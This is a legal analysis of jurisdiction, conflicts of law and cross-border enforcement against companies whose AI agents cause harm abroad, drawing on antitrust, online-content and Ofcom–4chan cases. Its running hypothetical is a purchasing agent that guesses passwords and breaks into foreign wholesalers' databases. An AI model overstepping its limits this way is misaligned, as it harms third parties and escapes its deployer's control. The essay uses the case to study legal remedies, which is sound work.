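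Some scholars would give priority to the state where the conduct took place, and others to the state with the closest connection to it. Krisch finds little sign that governments follow either idea, and most observers now treat the recognised grounds for jurisdiction as equal. A treaty can rank the claims, as the ship collision treaties do, but no treaty does this for AI agents. The nearest equivalent is the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose parties include the United States, Australia and Brazil. If several parties claim jurisdiction over the same computer crime, the convention only requires them to consult, where appropriate, about who should prosecute.

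A penalty in one country doesn't generally protect a company from a penalty in another. The rule against trying someone twice for the same offence usually applies only within one legal system, although EU members also apply it among themselves. So the Irish deployer could in principle face dozens of fines over one task.

### Who makes the rules in practice

Krisch argues that market power often decides questions that the law leaves open. A state with a large market can set conditions for entry, including on what a company does elsewhere. In 2011, for example, the EU's Court of Justice upheld a law that made airlines account for emissions from flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside European airspace. The Court reasoned that a plane landing in the EU was subject to EU jurisdiction.

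More than twenty states, including China, India, Russia and the United States, protested against the EU measure, and Congress passed a law to stop American airlines from complying with it. Krisch notes that the protesters were vague about which rule of international law the EU had broken. The EU eventually suspended the measure for practical reasons.

A small country could not have started that fight. Krisch calls the resulting system an oligarchy dominated by the United States and the EU. It can supply rules that no treaty provides, but people in weaker countries have no say in them. Krisch compares it with the nineteenth century, when Western powers ran their own courts in other countries. In the mid-1880s, Japan's ports had 44 such courts.

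Krisch also looks at which claims other governments tolerate. When a state's connection to the matter is weak, they object more to criminal penalties than to reporting duties, and they object most when a foreign rule overrides one of their own central policies. They object less if the rule follows an international standard or if the regulating state has consulted them. Uruguay could therefore probably require a foreign company to report its agents' break-ins without provoking much protest, but an order to stop training a model would likely meet more resistance.

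### The self-determination objection

Criddle (2024), in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, argues that much extraterritorial lawmaking is illegal, even when the state has a recognised ground for it. Two major human rights treaties give every people the right of self-determination, which Criddle reads as a right to live under laws of their own making. On this reading, a state that legislates for foreigners abroad subjects them to alien rule, even if it means well and never enforces the law.

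Criddle considers effects-based laws among the most suspect because they often forbid what local law permits. Antitrust law is one of the main examples, and Criddle also mentions the EU's rules on artificial intelligence. The problem remains even when a company deliberately sells in a foreign market. The company may have fair notice of that country's law, but it cannot consent to the law on behalf of the people of its home country.

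Criddle makes two exceptions. A state may regulate its own nationals abroad, and it may apply a rule that the other country's people have already accepted through a treaty or international custom. The second exception covers much of the harm that agents are likely to do. For example, the United States and Brazil have both joined the Budapest Convention, which requires its members to make unauthorised access to computers a crime, so an American company could hardly call a Brazilian law against such access alien rule.

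The objection is stronger against a French law telling a laboratory in Toronto how to test its models. But the people of Lyon also have a claim to self-determination. Canadians elected the government that allowed the tests, while the people of Lyon, whose hospital's computers failed, had no say in choosing it. Criddle thinks states have other effective ways to deal with threats such as cyberattacks. That may be true of France, but it is less convincing for a country with little influence over Canada.

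### Weighing the interests

American courts tried to restrain themselves by weighing other countries' interests against those of the United States. In *Timberlane* (1976), an Oregon company that wanted to export lumber from Honduras accused Bank of America of conspiring with others to keep it out of business there. The Ninth Circuit held that an effect on American trade did not by itself justify applying the Sherman Act. The judge also had to weigh seven factors to decide whether American interests were strong enough compared with those of other countries.

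The table applies those factors to the purchasing agent in a hypothetical case where a Mexican court must decide whether to apply Mexican law to the Irish deployer.

| *Timberlane* factor | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Conflict with foreign law or policy | Little, since Ireland also prohibits break-ins |
| Nationality and place of business | Favors Ireland |
| Which state can secure compliance | Favors Ireland, where the company is |
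| Size of the effects compared with those elsewhere | Favors Mexico, with $25.5 million of the $60 million lost |
| Purpose to harm the country | None |
| Foreseeability of the effects there | Favors Mexico, as a large market for medical equipment |
| Importance of conduct there compared with conduct elsewhere | Depends on whether the break-ins count as happening in Mexico |

Each line is fairly easy to fill in, but the *Timberlane* test has no fixed weights. A judge could claim to have followed it whether she applied Mexican law because she cared most about the victims or left the matter to Ireland because she cared most about where the company made its decisions.

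The test was also slow to apply. After the appeals court sent *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* back, the United States District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the defendants in 1983. The appeals court agreed in 1984, eleven years after the litigation began.

The Third Circuit adopted a similar approach in *Mannington Mills v. Congoleum* (1979), where one American flooring company accused another of getting foreign patents by fraud. The court listed ten factors for judges to consider, several of them about the remedy. They include whether the victim can sue abroad, whether the court can make its order effective, whether the order would force someone to break another country's law, and whether the United States would accept such an order from a foreign court. The last of these is useful in cases about agents. A Mexican judge who wants to shut down an Irish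 company's agent everywhere should consider how Mexico would react if an Irish judge did the same to a Mexican company.

In *Laker Airways v. Sabena* (1984), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to decide jurisdiction by balancing the countries' competing interests. It doubted that judges could neutrally weigh one government's policies against another's. It also observed that American courts using the balancing test had not declined jurisdiction when more than a trivial American interest was at stake.

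### *Hartford Fire* (1993)

The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in *Hartford Fire*, the case in which it restated the intent requirement for antitrust claims about imports. Nineteen state attorneys general sued London reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurance companies. The states alleged that the reinsurers had driven certain American environmental policies off the market by agreeing not to cover them. The reinsurers replied that their coordination was lawful in Britain. The trial judge dismissed the claims after weighing the *Timberlane* factors, but the Ninth Circuit weighed the same factors and reinstated them.

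The Supreme Court let the claims proceed by five votes to four. Justice Souter wrote for the majority that there was no "true conflict" between the two countries' laws, because British law did not require anything that American law prohibited. The reinsurers could have obeyed both by not making the agreement. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether comity would ever justify dismissing such a case.

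This rule is much easier to apply than a list of seven factors, but it always favors the stricter country. If Britain permits something and the United States forbids it, a company can obey both laws only by following American law. Britain's decision to let its reinsurers coordinate was also a policy, but the majority's rule gave it no weight. The British government had asked the Court to weigh all the interests. Canada went further and argued that the country where the conduct takes place should always prevail.

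Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, would have dismissed the claims. He thought the British interest "heavy" and the American one "slight", partly because Congress had exempted much of the insurance business from antitrust law. A former clerk who worked on the case points out on Transnational Litigation Blog that Scalia quoted selectively, including the part of one factor about where the activity took place but leaving out the part about substantial effects in the regulating country. In 2005 Scalia himself described a similar case-by-case approach as "a recipe for endless litigation and confusion."

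The majority left open what should happen when a company cannot obey both laws. The Second Circuit faced this question when it dismissed price-fixing claims against Chinese makers of vitamin C because Chinese law required them to coordinate their prices. The blog criticises that decision and argues that a court should excuse a company only if the company would probably face severe sanctions at home and has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. The Chinese companies had shown neither. The stricter approach seems better for AI too, since otherwise a government could protect its developers from foreign law by ordering them to do what other countries forbid.

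### Is restraint a legal duty?

Scalia took his factors from section 403 of the *Restatement (Third)*, published in 1987, which presented balancing as a requirement of international law. Even a state with a recognised ground for jurisdiction could not apply its law if doing so would be unreasonable, and eight factors helped to decide what was reasonable. If two states could each reasonably regulate the same conduct but their laws conflicted, a state was supposed to defer if the other's interest was clearly greater.

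The legal adviser to the US State Department was among those who disputed that international law required case-by-case balancing, and the *Restatement (Fourth)* dropped the claim. Dodge (2018) explains in *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* that the drafters did so because state practice did not support it. Section 405 of the new edition keeps a milder version as a matter of comity, allowing American courts to read additional limits into a statute if its text, history and purpose allow. This rule governs the interpretation of American laws and does not bind foreign courts.

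Ryngaert agrees that there was too little evidence for a customary rule, having found only two decisions that supported one, a German merger decision of 1982 and the US Supreme Court's decision in *Empagran*. In *Wood Pulp*, the EU's Court of Justice refused to consider the question. But Ryngaert thinks the new version is parochial. Congress legislates with American interests in mind, so a judge who asks what is reasonable under an American statute may apply it even when the foreign interests are weightier. Ryngaert would instead derive a duty of restraint from general principles of international law that don't depend on uniform state practice, such as proportionality and the ban on intervening in another state's affairs.

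In a reply to Ryngaert, Dodge (2021) argues that the new edition has not abandoned reasonableness as a rule of international law, because a state still needs a genuine connection to what it regulates. That requirement excludes states with no genuine connection to the agent, but it provides no basis for choosing among Mexico, Japan and Ireland, which are all connected to it.

The drafters seem right about what the law is, and Ryngaert is right that this leaves a gap. Ryngaert's general principles would fill little of it, because judges in Mexico City and Dublin could disagree about proportionality just as they could about the *Timberlane* factors. Krisch's more basic objection to balancing is that the judge assesses another country's interests from a distance. Courts could partly meet this objection by inviting the other government to explain its position, as Britain and Canada explained theirs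 on their own initiative in *Hartford Fire*.

### How far an order should reach

A court that applies its own law still has to decide how far its order should extend. Courts have faced this choice mainly in cases about online content.

In 2000 two French anti-racism groups sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. French law prohibits displaying such objects. Yahoo argued that it could not tell which users were French, but the court's experts estimated that it could identify about 70 percent of them from their internet addresses, and nearly 90 percent if it also asked users where they were. The Paris court ordered Yahoo to block access only from France, because the offence was displaying the items there, and set a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay after a three-month grace period.

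Yahoo soon banned most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, while denying that the French order was the reason. It also asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. The trial judge agreed on free speech grounds, but in 2006 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case without settling the free speech question. A local order can easily be followed by a worldwide change when a single policy is cheaper than many.

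In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, had accused Datalink, a former distributor, of selling copies of its products. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 Datalink pages from the Canadian version of its search engine, but Datalink moved its goods to new pages, and most of its customers were outside Canada. The Court reasoned that "[t]he Internet has no borders — its natural habitat is global". It saw no free speech problem in an order against unlawful sales, and said Google could ask for a change if the order required it to break another country's law.

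Google then obtained an American ruling that the order was unenforceable in the United States, and asked the British Columbia court to change the order. The judge refused in 2018 because Google could obey both courts, since American law gave it a right to keep the links but did not forbid it to remove them. The reasoning is the same as in *Hartford Fire*, where the stricter country also prevailed.

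The EU's Court of Justice was more cautious in *Google v. CNIL* (2019). People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. The French privacy regulator, CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for not removing such links worldwide. The Court held that EU law required removal only from the versions of the search engine for EU countries, and measures to prevent or seriously discourage users in the EU from finding the links on other versions. Countries balance privacy against access to information differently, and EU lawmakers had not clearly chosen to apply their balance outside the EU. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020.

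The Court accepted that the EU had the power to do more. Krisch points out that it said links visible outside the EU were likely to have "immediate and substantial effects" on a person inside it, which would justify a worldwide rule. It also left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in suitable cases. The following month, in a case about defamatory posts on Facebook, it held that national courts could order worldwide removal "within the framework of the relevant international law". Ryngaert notes that the Court did not specify which law it meant.

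An Australian court refused to extend a worldwide order in *eSafety Commissioner v. X Corp* (2024). After a bishop was stabbed during a livestreamed service in Sydney, the commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, told X to remove 65 posts showing the attack. X blocked them for users in Australia. The commissioner wanted them hidden everywhere, because Australians could get around the block with software that disguises a user's location. The court temporarily ordered this, but three weeks later Justice Kennett declined to extend the order.

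The Australian statute required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the posts. Justice Kennett did not think this included hiding them from the whole world, because an Australian official would then decide what people in every other country could see, which he considered contrary to comity. Expert evidence also indicated that an American court would be very unlikely to enforce the order. The commissioner dropped the case the next month.

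The different results make sense given what a worldwide order would make other countries give up. Hardly any country wants to protect the sale of copied goods, but countries disagree about whether the public should see violent news footage or old stories about private people. *Equustek* is therefore the better precedent for an order against an agent that breaks into computers. *X Corp* would be more relevant if the agent had published something illegal in Australia but lawful elsewhere.

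### Conflicting duties for an agent's operator

Most overlapping safety duties would not count as a conflict under *Hartford Fire*. If California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident and New York gives it 72 hours, the developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. Reporting to sixty regulators while engineers were still investigating would be a heavy burden, but the developer could still comply with every duty. A conflict would arise if one country's regulator required a public report and another country's police ordered the company to keep the incident secret.

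Demands for logs are more likely to cause real conflicts. Suppose the deployer has an office in Mexico City and ran the agent on servers in Shanghai. The server's location doesn't by itself make a Mexican demand for the logs unlawful. Dodge notes that when American courts have ordered companies in the United States to produce data stored abroad, other states have not protested as they would have if American officials had come to collect it. But Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. If China refused approval, the deployer would have to either defy the Mexican demand or break Chinese law.

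A court can sometimes avoid such a conflict by asking for fewer records. EU privacy law restricts sending personal data abroad but allows transfers that are necessary for legal claims. If the logs were in Ireland, Mexico would have a better chance of getting the entries about Mexican wholesalers, with the customers' names removed, than a full record of the agent's actions.

Japan's order to delete the agent also conflicts with Ireland's order to preserve it. But if Japan's purpose is to stop the damage, the company can disconnect the agent from the internet, stop running it and store a copy for the Irish investigators. The conflict would remain only if Japan insisted on destroying every copy. Disconnecting the agent could create a new conflict if another country required the company to keep the service running for hospitals that depended on it.

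### Switching an agent off in one country

A local block worked reasonably well for X because the harm occurred when people in Australia watched the video. Blocking Australian customers from using a purchasing agent would do little to protect Australian wholesalers, because the agent that breaks into their databases may be working for a dentist in Portugal.

A useful local order would tell the deployer to keep the agent away from computers in Australia, whoever the customer was. The deployer can do this if all the agent's internet traffic passes through a gateway it controls. The gateway can refuse connections to listed websites and to internet addresses in Australia, so the restriction doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. The restriction is less reliable if the agent can use another company's service, because that service might connect to an Australian site on the agent's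 behalf. The deployer can also stop part of a task already under way if it runs a separate sub-agent for each wholesaler and records where each one is working.

Local orders don't work well when the fault is in the model. A company often uses the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for customers everywhere, so retraining the model to respect password barriers would change it for all of them. The company could keep a safer version for Australian customers, but the Portuguese dentist would still be using the faulty one. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot switch off the copies that other people run, in Australia or anywhere else.

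Courts may therefore have good reason to make worldwide orders about agents more often than they do about web pages. An order to stop an agent from getting past password barriers could apply everywhere without overriding any country's policy, because no country has an interest in letting a purchasing agent break into wholesalers' databases. Shutting the agent down everywhere is harder to justify, since it would deprive hospitals in other countries of a service that is lawful there. A court should normally order a repair first, and use a worldwide shutdown only as a temporary measure while the agent is still causing serious damage. As in *Equustek*, it should also let the company ask it to change the order if another country's law forbids the company to comply.

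## Can a fine or judgment be enforced against a company abroad?

A country's enforcement jurisdiction stops at its border, so if the wholesaler in São Paulo wins its case in Brazil against a company that owns nothing there, it has to ask an Irish or American court to enforce the judgment. Courts regularly enforce foreign damages awards, but almost never fines imposed by foreign governments.

### Damages

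A court asked to enforce a foreign judgment for damages doesn't normally retry the case. It checks that the defendant had a fair hearing, that nobody obtained the judgment by fraud, and that enforcing it wouldn't offend local public policy. It also decides, by its own standards, whether the foreign court had a good enough reason to hear the case.

This last check can raise the targeting problem again after the victim has won. In the United States, state law mostly governs the recognition of foreign judgments, and California refuses to enforce a judgment if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. Judges often decide this by asking whether the defendant had the kind of contacts with the foreign country that the US Constitution would require. The developer could therefore ignore the Brazilian lawsuit and later argue in California that it never targeted Brazil.

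Irish courts are stricter and enforce a judgment from outside the EU only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or submitted to its courts. Canadian courts accept a "real and substantial connection" between the case and the foreign court, but Ireland's Supreme Court declined to adopt that rule in *Flightlease* (2012). The Irish deployer has no office in Brazil, so its safest course is to stay away from the Brazilian trial, since arguing the merits there could count as submitting. A French judgment would be easier to enforce in Ireland, because EU countries enforce each other's civil judgments almost automatically.

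The wholesaler would do better to sue in Ireland in the first place. Under EU rules, an Irish judge normally decides a claim like this under the law of the country where the damage occurred, even if that country is outside the EU. The judge would therefore apply Brazilian law to an Irish company and issue an Irish judgment, which needs no recognition there. This works for a large loss but may not for a small one. In the hospital chain example, each of the ten Uruguayan firms lost $25,000, which might not cover the lawyers' fees, and Irish law generally forbids outsiders to finance a lawsuit in return for a share of the winnings.

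### The Hague Judgments Convention

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention was meant to make civil judgments easier to enforce abroad. It has been in force since September 2023, and its parties include the EU, Ukraine, Uruguay and the UK. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it.

The Convention probably wouldn't help a Uruguayan firm enforce a judgment against the Irish deployer, even though both countries are bound by it. It lists the connections between a case and a court that other countries must accept. For harm outside a contract, the main entry covers only death, physical injury, and damage to or loss of tangible property, and a corrupted database is hard to describe as tangible property. The act that directly caused the harm must also have occurred in the country whose court gave the judgment, regardless of where the victim suffered the loss. Even if the agent had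 wrecked an X-ray machine in Montevideo, the deployer would argue that the act occurred in Ireland, where it manages the agent, or in Finland, where the servers are.

The Convention thus leaves out effects jurisdiction almost completely. It also excludes defamation, privacy, intellectual property, most antitrust cases and all administrative matters. It doesn't cover temporary protective orders either, so it would not help a court that wanted to disconnect an agent that was still doing damage. Countries can still enforce more judgments under their own law, but the treaty adds very little for someone who suffered computer losses and had no prior relationship with the defendant.

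### Fines and taxes

US Chief Justice Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Courts in many countries follow the same rule, and traditionally apply it to foreign taxes too. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court explained what counts as a penalty under this rule. A New York statute made company directors who signed false statements liable for the company's debts. The Court held that this liability was not a penalty in the international sense, because it compensated a creditor rather than punishing a wrong against the public.

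A regulator can't avoid the rule by turning its fine into a court judgment. Wisconsin tried this against an insurance company, and in 1888 the Supreme Court refused to enforce the judgment because it was for fines. Under the same reasoning, an American court could enforce a Brazilian award to the wholesaler but refuse to collect a Brazilian fine for the same break-in. European privacy regulators have had similar trouble collecting their fines against Clearview.

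The rule against enforcing foreign penalties keeps judges from having to decide which foreign governments' punishments deserve their help. A court that collected British fines but refused Russian ones would be making foreign policy. That concern remains even when both countries prohibit the conduct, as they do with computer intrusion, though the rule seems hard to defend in those cases. Governments can agree by treaty to collect each other's fines, as EU countries have done for many of theirs.

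A regulator without such a treaty may have more success if it seeks compensation for victims. In 2004 an Australian appeals court let an American receiver recover the proceeds of a credit card fraud, although the Federal Trade Commission, a US government agency, had started the case. The money was mainly for the people whose cards the fraudsters had charged.

### Ofcom and 4chan

A dispute between Ofcom, the British regulator, and the American website 4chan has tested how far a fine can be enforced against a company with no presence or assets in the country. 4chan's users post pictures and comments, mostly anonymously. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers foreign services with a significant number of British users, and Ofcom thought 4chan qualified. To sell advertising, 4chan had claimed more than 20 million visitors a month, over 7 percent of them British (about 1.4 million people), according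 to the court opinion quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026).

On 14 April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's written assessment of the risk that users would encounter illegal content. It also asked about the company's worldwide revenue. 4chan provided neither, and on 13 October Ofcom fined it £20,000. Ofcom added a daily penalty of £100, capped at 60 days, which brought the total to £26,000 (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

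In August 2025, 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, had already asked a federal court in Washington to declare the Act unenforceable against them (Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025)). They argued that Ofcom's demands violated their constitutional rights and a federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post. They also objected that Ofcom had emailed its notices instead of using the legal assistance treaty between the US and the UK, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*. Ofcom replied that it was immune from suit as part of a foreign state (MLex's *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says* (2025)).

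While that argument was pending, Ofcom imposed much larger fines. *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026), published on 19 March, lists £450,000 for having no age checks, £50,000 for not assessing the risk of illegal content, and £20,000 for terms of service that did not explain how the site protects people from such content. 4chan had until 2 April to comply or face daily penalties of up to £800 in all. Ofcom stressed that the Act doesn't restrict what people in other countries can see.

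On 15 September 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the forums' American lawsuit against Ofcom. American law lets people sue foreign governments over commercial activity, but he found that Ofcom was regulating, which private businesses don't do. Curcio (2026) reports in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that the forums lost because they used American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". Ofcom welcomed the ruling, which protects it from being sued in the United States but doesn't help it collect fines there.

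Judge Contreras also described what might happen if Ofcom tried to collect, in a passage that Byrne (2026) quotes at length in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and his title is less reliable than the quotations. Contreras observed that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and cited a British libel judgment as an example. He added that they don't have to enforce foreign penalties even when the Constitution is no obstacle, a point neither side had raised. These remarks don't bind any later court, and Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights.

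The rule against enforcing foreign penalties is probably a better defense for 4chan than free speech. Its largest fine was for failing to keep children away from pornography, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites. A judge who doubted the free speech argument because of that ruling could still decline to collect money for the British treasury.

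Ofcom later renewed its demand for the £520,000, and Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster (Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*). On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point when "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money." Her statement is closer to an accurate description of the law than to the admission of defeat Byrne calls it, and Ofcom says it is still pursuing everyone who has missed a payment deadline.

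The overall record of enforcement is poor. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines against 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid their fines, which totalled £135,000. Most of the targets were small foreign services, some incorporated in places that publish little about company ownership.

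Enforcement can also be judged by whether companies change what they do. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that a pornography provider had introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a Guido Fawkes report that, of the nine providers that had not paid, four had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. A block is easy to get around, but it largely achieves the law's purpose. Byrne himself writes that Ofcom sent orders to around 200 American platforms and that only four refused. If that is right, most of the others took some notice of a regulator that could not have forced them to.

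A website can satisfy Ofcom by withdrawing from Britain, but the deployer of a purchasing agent might have no British customers and therefore no service to withdraw. It would then have to restrict its agent instead.

### Blocking statutes

The 4chan case depended on ordinary rules about immunity and penalties. Some countries go further with blocking statutes, which forbid or penalise complying with a foreign state's orders, or bar their enforcement at home.

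Several laws that block foreign demands and judgments date from disputes over American antitrust law. In the 1970s the American company Westinghouse sued foreign uranium producers for fixing prices, and their governments objected to its demands for documents and triple damages. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets a minister forbid businesses to comply with such demands. It also stops British courts from enforcing multiple damages, and lets a British company that has paid them sue to recover the amount beyond compensation. If a company paid $30 million for a loss of $10 million, it could recover $20 million from the American plaintiff if the plaintiff had assets in Britain to seize.

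Blocking statutes did not greatly deter American judges. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over documents for foreign lawsuits did not prevent an American court from demanding them. A blocking statute protects only what is inside the country that passed it, so a company with property in both countries may be punished in both.

The United States has since adopted its own law blocking some foreign judgments. In 2005 an English court ordered the American writer Rachel Ehrenfeld to pay damages to a Saudi businessman over a book that had sold 23 copies in England. Her case led to the SPEECH Act of 2010, which Congress passed unanimously, as R Street Institute's *What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act* notes. The act stops American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment if it falls short of American free speech standards or if the foreign court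 did not meet American standards for jurisdiction over the defendant.

The GRANITE Act, a bill before both houses of Congress in late October 2026, would extend this approach to online safety law. According to R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026), it would bar federal and state courts from enforcing any foreign judgment, fine, order or demand based on a foreign censorship law. Companies could also sue the foreign regulator for a ruling that its demand is unenforceable, which 4chan could not do because the regulator had immunity. They could not win damages or seize the regulator's assets (Alexandersson (2026), in *GRANITE ACT*). Byrne says that a rival bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, would also remove foreign regulators' immunity.

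Wyoming legislators have tried to counter foreign censorship laws at the state level. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming GRANITE Act*, a bill for the 2026 session, proposed letting people sue foreign states over such laws. An amended version kept the bans on recognising foreign censorship judgments and helping to enforce them (Byrne, 2026, *The Diet GRANITE Act*). A working draft for the 2027 session, also titled *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (Wyoming Legislature, 2026), has the same aim. R Street supports the goal but thinks it belongs in federal law, because the SPEECH Act worked by setting one national rule.

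American courts already tend to refuse to enforce foreign penalties, so these bills would change less than their supporters suggest. They also could not protect assets abroad. Alexandersson points out that most large social media companies have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, from which EU authorities could still collect.

For AI, much would depend on what counts as censorship. An order to keep an agent out of other people's databases plainly isn't censorship, but a foreign rule about what a chatbot may say about a politician might well be. A duty to publish a safety plan falls between the two, because an American developer could argue that the foreign government was compelling it to speak.

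### Suspects and evidence

Criminal cases can cross borders through extradition, in which one country hands a suspect over to another for trial. Most countries require a treaty, and only people can be extradited, not companies. The conduct usually has to be a serious crime in both countries. Guessing passwords to enter a stranger's computer qualifies if the suspect meant to do it. Failing to send Ofcom a risk assessment can be a crime in Britain but has no American equivalent, so 4chan's managers are unlikely to be extradited while they stay in the United States. Some countries, including Brazil, also refuse to extradite most of their own citizens.

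At least early in a case, getting evidence often matters more than getting the suspect. Under mutual legal assistance treaties, prosecutors send a request to the other country's government, which gets a court order if it needs one and passes on the results. In 2013 a White House review group estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months. Cloud companies may delete connection records long before that. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime helps a little, because a member preparing a full request can first ask another member to have the data preserved for at least 60 days.

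The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that let British and Australian investigators send orders directly to American technology companies. The agreements cover only offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and investigators can't use them to target Americans or American companies. Australia's agreement would not have helped with OpenAI, because OpenAI is an American company and Australia's basic computer-access offence has a maximum sentence of two years.

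Victims with a civil claim can use section 1782, a US federal statute that lets a judge order a person or company in the district to produce evidence for a foreign case. The wholesaler could ask a federal judge in California for the developer's records while suing in Ireland or Brazil. The judge can refuse. AMD used the statute to seek Intel's documents for a European Commission investigation, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the law allowed a judge to order their production. The trial judge then turned AMD down, partly because the Commission had said it didn't want the documents.

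### What a state can do at home

A state has much more power over a company that does business in its territory. Griffiths describes collecting a fine from a company with British assets as "relatively straightforward", because Ofcom can get a judgment from a British court and send in bailiffs. A court can also order local customers to pay the creditor what they owe the company.

Brazil showed in 2024 how effective these measures can be. X, the social network, had refused to block certain accounts and closed its Brazilian office. A Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, had the site blocked nationwide and froze the bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company which Elon Musk controlled along with X. The court took about 18 million reais from the two companies to pay X's fines. X then appointed a Brazilian representative and paid the rest, and the site returned in October after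 more than five weeks. Taking money from Starlink was the most doubtful step, because Starlink was a separate company with other shareholders and had not committed the violations.

If a company has no local money, a state can put pressure on the businesses it depends on. In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. App stores can stop offering an app, and a cloud company can close an account. Griffiths says that Ofcom can't get a court order merely because a company hasn't paid a fine, and can't start the process once a site has blocked British visitors, even though the site could remove the block the next day. Ofcom wants both rules changed.

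If Brazil blocked the purchasing service, the deployer might lose some customers there, but agents working for customers elsewhere could still enter Brazilian databases. Closing the deployer's cloud account in Finland would stop the agent, but Brazil could do this only with Finland's help or if the cloud company also did business in Brazil.

Governments can also refuse to buy from a company. They do not need a court order against the company to do this, though procurement laws and trade agreements usually require a good reason. The threat is serious, but only to laboratories that want government contracts.

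Finally, a country can arrest a company's executives when they enter its territory. In 2006 American police arrested David Carruthers, the British chief executive of an online betting company, as he changed planes in Dallas on his way from London to Costa Rica. His company was listed on the London Stock Exchange and its business was legal in Britain, but it took bets from Americans. He later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 33 months in prison. Such an arrest requires a crime that the individual committed, so it is little use against executives whose AI agent did something none of them intended. It is also easy to abuse, since a government could use it to hold a foreign engineer hostage in a dispute with the engineer's employer.

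### Three defendants

The prospects of making someone pay, or even of proving what happened, vary greatly with who ran the agent.

| Defendant | Most promising route | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory with local revenue | Local assets and the threat of losing the market | Logs of the task, the safeguards in use, what staff knew | The laboratory |
| Small foreign deployer with no local business | A lawsuit in the deployer's own country | The agent's instructions and actions, proof of who was running it | The deployer, its cloud host, the model's developer, the victim |
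| Unidentified person running a downloaded model | A criminal investigation | Connection records, account and payment details, the computer itself | The victim, hosting and internet providers, payment firms, the suspect |

A large laboratory will usually fight in court and then pay if it loses. When Ofcom demanded data about harmful content, Meta, TikTok and X challenged the demands in the High Court in London rather than ignore them, and lost in October 2026 (The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026)). Meta has also gone to court over how Ofcom uses worldwide revenue to calculate fines, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*.

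This leverage is weaker in a small market. Suppose a laboratory earns $30 billion a year worldwide and $300 million of it in one country. A fine of 10 percent of worldwide revenue, the maximum under the British Act, would equal ten years of local revenue. The laboratory might leave the country instead of paying, so in practice a country with a small market can't collect the largest fine its law allows. Evidence is the harder problem. The laboratory holds nearly all of it, and a regulator that has only the victim's server logs can't tell whether the laboratory has handed over everything. The regulator can threaten daily fines for incomplete answers, but it needs an independent record to check those answers against.

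A small deployer is the most frustrating of the three to pursue, because the people it harmed may know who it is and still be unable to collect. Brazil could fine the Irish company, but Ireland would almost certainly not collect the fine. The wholesaler's best chance is to sue in Ireland, though even with complete evidence it can't recover money the company doesn't have. The wholesaler should start by saving its own logs of which internet addresses connected to its database and when. The Finnish host can link those addresses to the deployer's account. The deployer's records should include the agent's instructions, and the American developer may have copies of the prompts and the model's answers, though probably not for long. If the deployer goes bankrupt or deletes its logs, those copies could be the only remaining evidence of how the agent came to guess a password.

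The developer of a downloaded model usually has no usage records to give investigators, because the model runs on someone else's computer and sends no data back. Investigators have to work backwards from the victim's logs. An internet address may lead to a rented server in Finland. The host's records may then show a prepaid card or a cryptocurrency payment, and the sign-in history may lead to a home connection in a third country. Each step may require a request to another government, and a privacy service that keeps no records can end the search.

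Until someone identifies the person running the agent, the victim's country can block the addresses and ask the host to shut down the server, but the person can rent another within minutes. If the police find a suspect, they still need the computer, because the instructions stored on it may be the only proof of whether the suspect told the agent to break in or just asked it to find cheap X-ray sensors.

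## How could safety duties on agents be made enforceable across borders?

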